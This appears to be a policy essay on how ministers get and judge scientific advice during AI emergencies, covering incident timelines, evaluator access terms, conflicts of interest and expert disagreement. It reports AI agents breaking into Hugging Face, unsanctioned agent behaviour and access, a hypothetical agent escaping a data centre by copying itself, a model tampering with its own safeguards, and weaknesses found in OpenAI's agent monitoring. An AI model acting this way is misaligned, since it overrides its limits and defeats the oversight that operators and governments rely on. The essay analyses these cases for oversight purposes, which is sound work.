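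The two documents can be reconciled, although a reader who saw both could easily think they conflicted. An opponent can record encrypted military messages today and decrypt them in ten years, which is already a concern for someone protecting a submarine's design but not for someone paying for groceries online. The agencies would have caused less confusion if both documents had explained this.

The joint statement's denial of an "immediate and widespread" threat is also looser than it appears. It would be true if the threat were immediate but narrow, or widespread but five years away, and a bank would respond very differently to each. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the agencies didn't specify which systems the discoveries affected. A mathematician she interviewed called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

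Many reports linked the warning to papers that Anthropic had released on 30 November or 1 December (accounts differ). Unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematical problems behind two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The method would need a quantum computer and would beat existing methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation.

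A headline that reports only that AI has found a faster attack can be correct but badly misleading, because the attack may be faster only for keys larger than anyone uses. In an invented example, the best existing attack on a key of size *n* takes 2^(0.3*n) steps, and a new one takes 2^(60 + 0.2*n). For a key of size 400, the existing attack takes 2^120 steps and the new one takes 2^140, about a million times as many. The two are equal at size 600. At size 1,000 the new attack is about a trillion times faster, but nobody uses keys that large.

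Anthropic separated the present danger from the long-term one better than the agencies did. It had tried and failed to extend the method into a practical threat, and it still considered the two standards among the strongest available. But the result lowered its long-term confidence in the type of mathematics behind both. Anthropic had shown drafts to outside cryptographers, and anyone with the right training can now check the published proofs. This kind of finding is therefore much easier to verify than a claim about an agent whose logs only one company holds.

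The papers may not be the discoveries the agencies had in mind. The joint statement refers to several companies, and the two standards that Anthropic studied are among those the government wants people to adopt. It would be strange to warn people about a weakness in a standard while advising them to adopt it, unless the weakness made no practical difference. The agencies may have been referring partly to something unpublished, possibly in older methods. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that outside experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, although they too recommended moving quickly to the new methods.

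The practical advice was sensible in any case. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wanted operators to list where they used vulnerable encryption and to give priority to protections built into hardware, which they might be unable to change after buying the equipment. Trump had already ordered a faster transition in June, so the discoveries added urgency to an existing policy. Officials could issue advice quickly because they had spent years preparing for a similar danger from quantum computers.

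### How long each step took

These dates are more reliable for the public stages than for the private ones. A minister may have heard about Mythos before AISI published anything, and American officials clearly knew about the encryption discoveries before 2 December. When advice is given in secret, a publication date shows only the latest time by which the government knew. The published wording may also differ from what advisers said privately, so these cases can't show whether an adviser gave Burnham a percentage for the attack on the benefits system, or whether he asked for one.

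The public dates leave out incidents that nobody noticed or reported, as they left out the Medicare access until September. The true average delay could therefore be far longer than these cases suggest.

Two patterns still seem worth acting on. Governments learned soonest when they held the evidence themselves, because their own systems were under attack or their own scientists had the model. They waited longest in the Medicare case, where the agents belonged to a private company abroad. The fastest technical claims also had the least published evidence. After four days, ministers attributed the attack on the benefits system to AI without publishing evidence, whereas METR took about six weeks to explain the Hugging Face attack in detail. Advisers can give both a quick answer and a later, detailed one if they label the first as provisional and give a date for the second.

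Governments could improve this record by publishing, after each emergency, when officials asked for technical advice, received a first opinion and made a decision. The advice itself could stay classified. The times would be of very little use to an attacker, and Parliament could use them to see whether the next response was faster.

| Case and start of the count | Step | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos: Anthropic's announcement in April | AISI published its findings | 6 days |
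| | Ministers wrote to businesses | 6 to 14 days |
| Medicare: access on 18 June | Australian government received notice | 84 days |
| | Parliamentary hearing | 110 days |
| Hugging Face: end of the attack on 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | 3 days |
| | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible | 7 days |
| | OpenAI disclosed this | 8 days |
| | METR and Redwood published their reports | 44 days |
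| | British minister promised a capability for such incidents | 91 days |
| AISI's letter: dated 29 November | Publication, and announcement of the AI Cabinet Committee | 1 day |
| Department for Work and Pensions: detection on 26 November | Department disclosed an incident | 1 day |
| | Department confirmed a deliberate attack | 2 days |
| | Ministers attributed it to AI tools | 4 days |
| Encryption: Anthropic's papers, 30 November or 1 December | NSA advisory and joint statement | 1 to 2 days |

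## Company scientists, public warnings and the independence of advice

The best person to interpret an AI agent's logs is often an engineer at the company that built it. She may recognise in a minute an entry that an outsider would need a day to explain. But she may also own company shares that would lose value if the minister acted on her explanation.

Suppose that, in the invented case of the escaping agent, the engineer's shares are worth £2 million and a forced shutdown would cut their price by a tenth. Frank advice could cost her £200,000. She may be honest, but the minister can't tell whether the money influenced her choice between 10% and 20%. The bias could also go the other way, because an employee who wants her company to slow down might exaggerate the danger. Ministers could allow for the bias if they knew its direction, but they usually won't know it.

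Anthropic floated on the stock market on 19 November 2026, according to Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI. After that, news of an incident could change its employees' wealth within minutes.

### The model that AISI didn't receive

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that AISI, which had tested the company's earlier models before release, did not get this one, although similar American organisations did. Access is voluntary, so Anthropic broke no rule. It gave no reason for withholding the model. Minval's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report, says some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for the refusal. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent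 assessment of how losing access to new models would affect Britain.

Later that month a British official confirmed that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The stated aim was to ensure the models were secure before anyone shared them abroad. The request makes the officials' suspicion about Mythos 5.1 more plausible. It doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra either shortly before Mythos 5.1 came out or only days after. By 12 October AISI again had major American models before their release, ITPro reported.

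The gap lasted six weeks at most. If Mythos 5.1 had caused an emergency during that time, AISI's staff would have had to start with what they knew about its predecessors. Britain learned that it needs the American government's consent as well as Anthropic's, so good relations with the company may not be enough.

Relying on a company for access to its models can affect scientists' advice even while that access continues. Shortly before the refusal, AISI had published findings about unsanctioned behaviour by agents running Mythos 5. Nothing in the public record connects the two events, but scientists who need a company's permission to see its next model have a reason to soften what they say about the current one.

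### Telephoning the chief executive

On Saturday 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind. According to 10 Downing Street, he asked what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace of progress worried them, and what governments should do. Its announcement does not include their answers. Burnham planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI later.

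A call like this is quick, and a chief executive can order engineers to open the logs. But in the last question, Burnham asked company heads to recommend the rules for their own industry. Amodei had argued publicly since September for a slower pace, so his answer was probably predictable. Two days after the call, he announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV. It is not known whether the call influenced the delay.

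In an emergency, the minister should use the call to get a named engineer, the complete logs and permission for AISI to question staff. An AISI scientist on the line could notice when an answer is true of only part of the system, as Madarame's was at Fukushima.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have often controlled what outside testers publish. METR (2026) disclosed that it signed a confidentiality agreement when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. In September, Amodei and Altman both promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.

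The table gives the main terms so far. The Anthropic terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and the OpenAI terms come from Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. "Alignment" refers to whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people see roughly what the company's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
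| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
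| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, although OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

METR will also examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, a narrower study than it had proposed.

Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a weekend, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal.

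Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview and which researchers Transluce can consult. The magazine has a stake in the matter because its parent company has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article describes are public. Zvi adds that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

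Outside researchers can find flaws even with brief access. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's specialists first thought the flaws were useless, then combined them with another technique in an attack that succeeded about half the time. But the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and acknowledged that those agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

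METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It still needs companies to invite it. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. However, bank inspectors work for the regulator, and the bank cannot choose or remove them.

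In an emergency, METR's six people at Anthropic might be the first outsiders to see the logs. The terms NDTV describes concern publication, so AISI should find out beforehand whether those six people can also call officials at any hour.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR.

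OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. Its statement appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

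In the next emergency, what the remaining staff believe about the three dismissals may matter more than whether OpenAI had good grounds for them. The three researchers feared that the company's handling of the case had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). An engineer who thinks a call to METR or AISI could end her career will probably ask a lawyer first. A few days later Narayan urged AI companies to listen when their scientists warn of severe dangers, but he had no law to make them.

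### Advisers and advocates

Many company scientists also want to change policy. *The Honest Broker* (2007), by the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., distinguishes several roles for experts. An issue advocate tries to narrow the decision maker's choice to one option. An honest broker widens or clarifies the choice by explaining the options and their likely effects. A science arbiter only answers factual questions.

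If the minister asked about the escaping agent, an arbiter might tell her there was a 3% chance that a complete copy would be outside the data centre by 18:00. An advocate would tell her to shut the data centre down. An honest broker would tell her that she could shut it down, isolate a few racks or wait for the logs, and would explain what each option would probably do to the agent and the hospitals.

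Pielke regards open advocacy as a normal part of democracy but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists present the policy they prefer as if the evidence required it. He also thinks a group with varied views can act as an honest broker more easily than one person. Critics reply that nobody can list every option and that choosing which ones to include is a judgement. For example, an adviser who forgets that technicians could isolate the racks unintentionally narrows the minister's choice.

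### The warnings of 2026

The "Pacing the Frontier" petition was open advocacy, since it asked the American government to pace AI development. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang, one of the 1,386 signatories, guessed that they made up 8–10% of employees at the leading AI companies. If that is right, those companies employed roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people, at least nine-tenths of whom had not signed. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the petition. The number of signatures shows that the worry extends well beyond a few eccentrics, but a minister can't use it to estimate how likely the danger is.

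Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. According to LBC, he said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zvi's newsletter later listed Coxon's pledge to donate his equity. His resignation and pledge are good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, responded by putting the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". His estimate covered ten years, while Coxon's deadline was little more than four years away. If the risk were exactly 10% over ten years and the same every year, it would be about 4% by the end of 2030. The estimate was also imprecise, because "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. But Hubinger gave a number and a period and made clear that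 it was his personal view, which is close to what an arbiter does.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. When he briefed members of Congress in 2026, he could speak more freely than Hubinger, but, as often happens when advisers become independent, he no longer had an employee's knowledge of unreleased models.

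In September more than 20 researchers published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports that in some of their tentative extrapolations, AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Advisers can check that forecast against measurements before then, which is harder to do with a forecast of extinction.

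These warnings are good reasons to prepare before an emergency, but a minister could not use them to decide whether to close a data centre during one. An expert who has signed a petition can still read a log accurately, but the chair should know about the signature, as she should about any shares the expert owns.

### The sceptics' case

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models are unreliable on unfamiliar problems and lack a sound model of the world. In September he disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, so today's weaknesses may not last. But Marcus's caution is useful when officials credit an agent with abilities that nobody has observed.

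Governments still have reason for concern even if Marcus is right. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being superintelligent, and an unreliable agent may do damage because it misunderstands its task. Marcus told a Senate hearing in 2023 that AI systems should undergo a safety review before wide release.

Other critics suspect that the warnings are marketing, since calling a product dangerously powerful could attract investors before a flotation. This suspicion is more plausible for company announcements than for Coxon, who left, or the petitioners, who asked for restrictions on their own industry. A claim that helps to sell shares can also be true, and if AISI can reproduce what a company claims about its model, the company's motive matters little.

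### When credible experts are far apart

Experts and forecasters disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause extinction. In November Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' view that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) puts the median expert's date for AGI at 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming AGI arrives this century. Hubinger's minimum estimate of the risk of extinction is 10%, which is 25 times the 0.4% that the median superforecaster gave in 2022. The superforecasters' estimate also covered a longer period, up to 2100. If each risk is spread evenly over its period, Hubinger's annual risk is about 200 times theirs.

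A minister can't settle that dispute in an afternoon, and often she doesn't have to. Two experts whose forecasts for AGI differ by 23 years may still agree on whether a password works, so she should ask them about the emergency first.

Sometimes they will disagree about the emergency as well. Suppose a company suspects that a model in training has tampered with its own safeguards. One expert puts the chance of a £20 billion disaster at 20% and another puts it at 0.1%. The minister can stop the training for three days, which would cost £10 million, or for a year, which would cost £1 billion. If either step would prevent the whole loss, the three-day stop is worth its cost at any probability above 0.05%, so both experts' estimates justify it even though one is 200 times the other.

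The disagreement matters for the year-long stop, which needs a probability above 5%. To order it, the minister would have to think there was at least a one in four chance that the more worried expert was right. She can order the three-day stop now and use the time to find out why the experts disagree. She should also ask whether the short stop would work. If it would prevent only half the loss, its threshold rises to 0.1%, and the less worried expert's figure no longer clearly supports it.

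### Remedies and their costs

Declaring interests takes almost no time if advisers file their declarations beforehand. The form should cover employers, shares, research funding and public positions on AI policy. Excluding everyone with an interest would remove many of the people who understand the model, so the chair could let a company engineer explain the logs and then ask him to leave while the group discusses a shutdown. The engineer should also promise not to trade shares on what he has heard.

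Declaring a conflict of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they gave even higher figures, and their listeners didn't discount the advice enough. A minister who hears that an adviser owns shares should therefore get a second opinion, because she is unlikely to know how much to discount the advice.

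That opinion could come from government testing staff. The main cost is years of salaries and training, since a government can't build such a team quickly. AISI's scientists still need access to the model, although they can examine models with public weights without anyone's consent. METR, for example, has tested two DeepSeek models without the company's involvement. Government scientists may also hope to work at an AI company later, so they need rules on declaring interests too.

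*Paired teams* can test a judgement when there is no time for outside review. One team argues from the logs that the agent has escaped, the other argues that it hasn't, and each names the evidence that most damages its case. If the exercise takes 45 minutes, it uses much of the two hours that experts may have, which is a particular problem when only six people can read the logs. Choosing the teams is also risky. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts called Team B reassess Soviet military power. Its members were chosen largely for their suspicion of Soviet intentions, and several of their alarming conclusions proved exaggerated. Where possible, the chair should use people who already disagree. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* that real dissenters stimulated more original thinking than people playing the part.

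Published advice lets outside experts find mistakes, but it can conflict with secrecy, especially because an agent still on the internet might read it. Removing the dangerous details takes time from people dealing with the emergency. Advisers could publish the probability, their confidence and the names of the bodies they consulted on the first day, and the evidence on a fixed date later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive. Each redaction should be labelled with the reason that applies, because there is a stronger case for withholding information that endangers the public than for withholding trade secrets.

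Sharing secrets with evaluators also creates risks. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which was for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

*Protected channels for employees* could give a government the earliest warning. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. It doesn't protect reports to METR or to a British minister, so someone in Korbak's position might not be covered. A British channel would need a number that specialists answer at night and a way to check a report without exposing the caller. If only four people know about a fault, even a careful question to the company may reveal who called. Officials could instead ask for a routine batch of logs that happens to include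 the relevant hour, but that may take an hour or two. If the caller says that the agent is already copying itself, they may have to ask the company directly and protect her afterwards.
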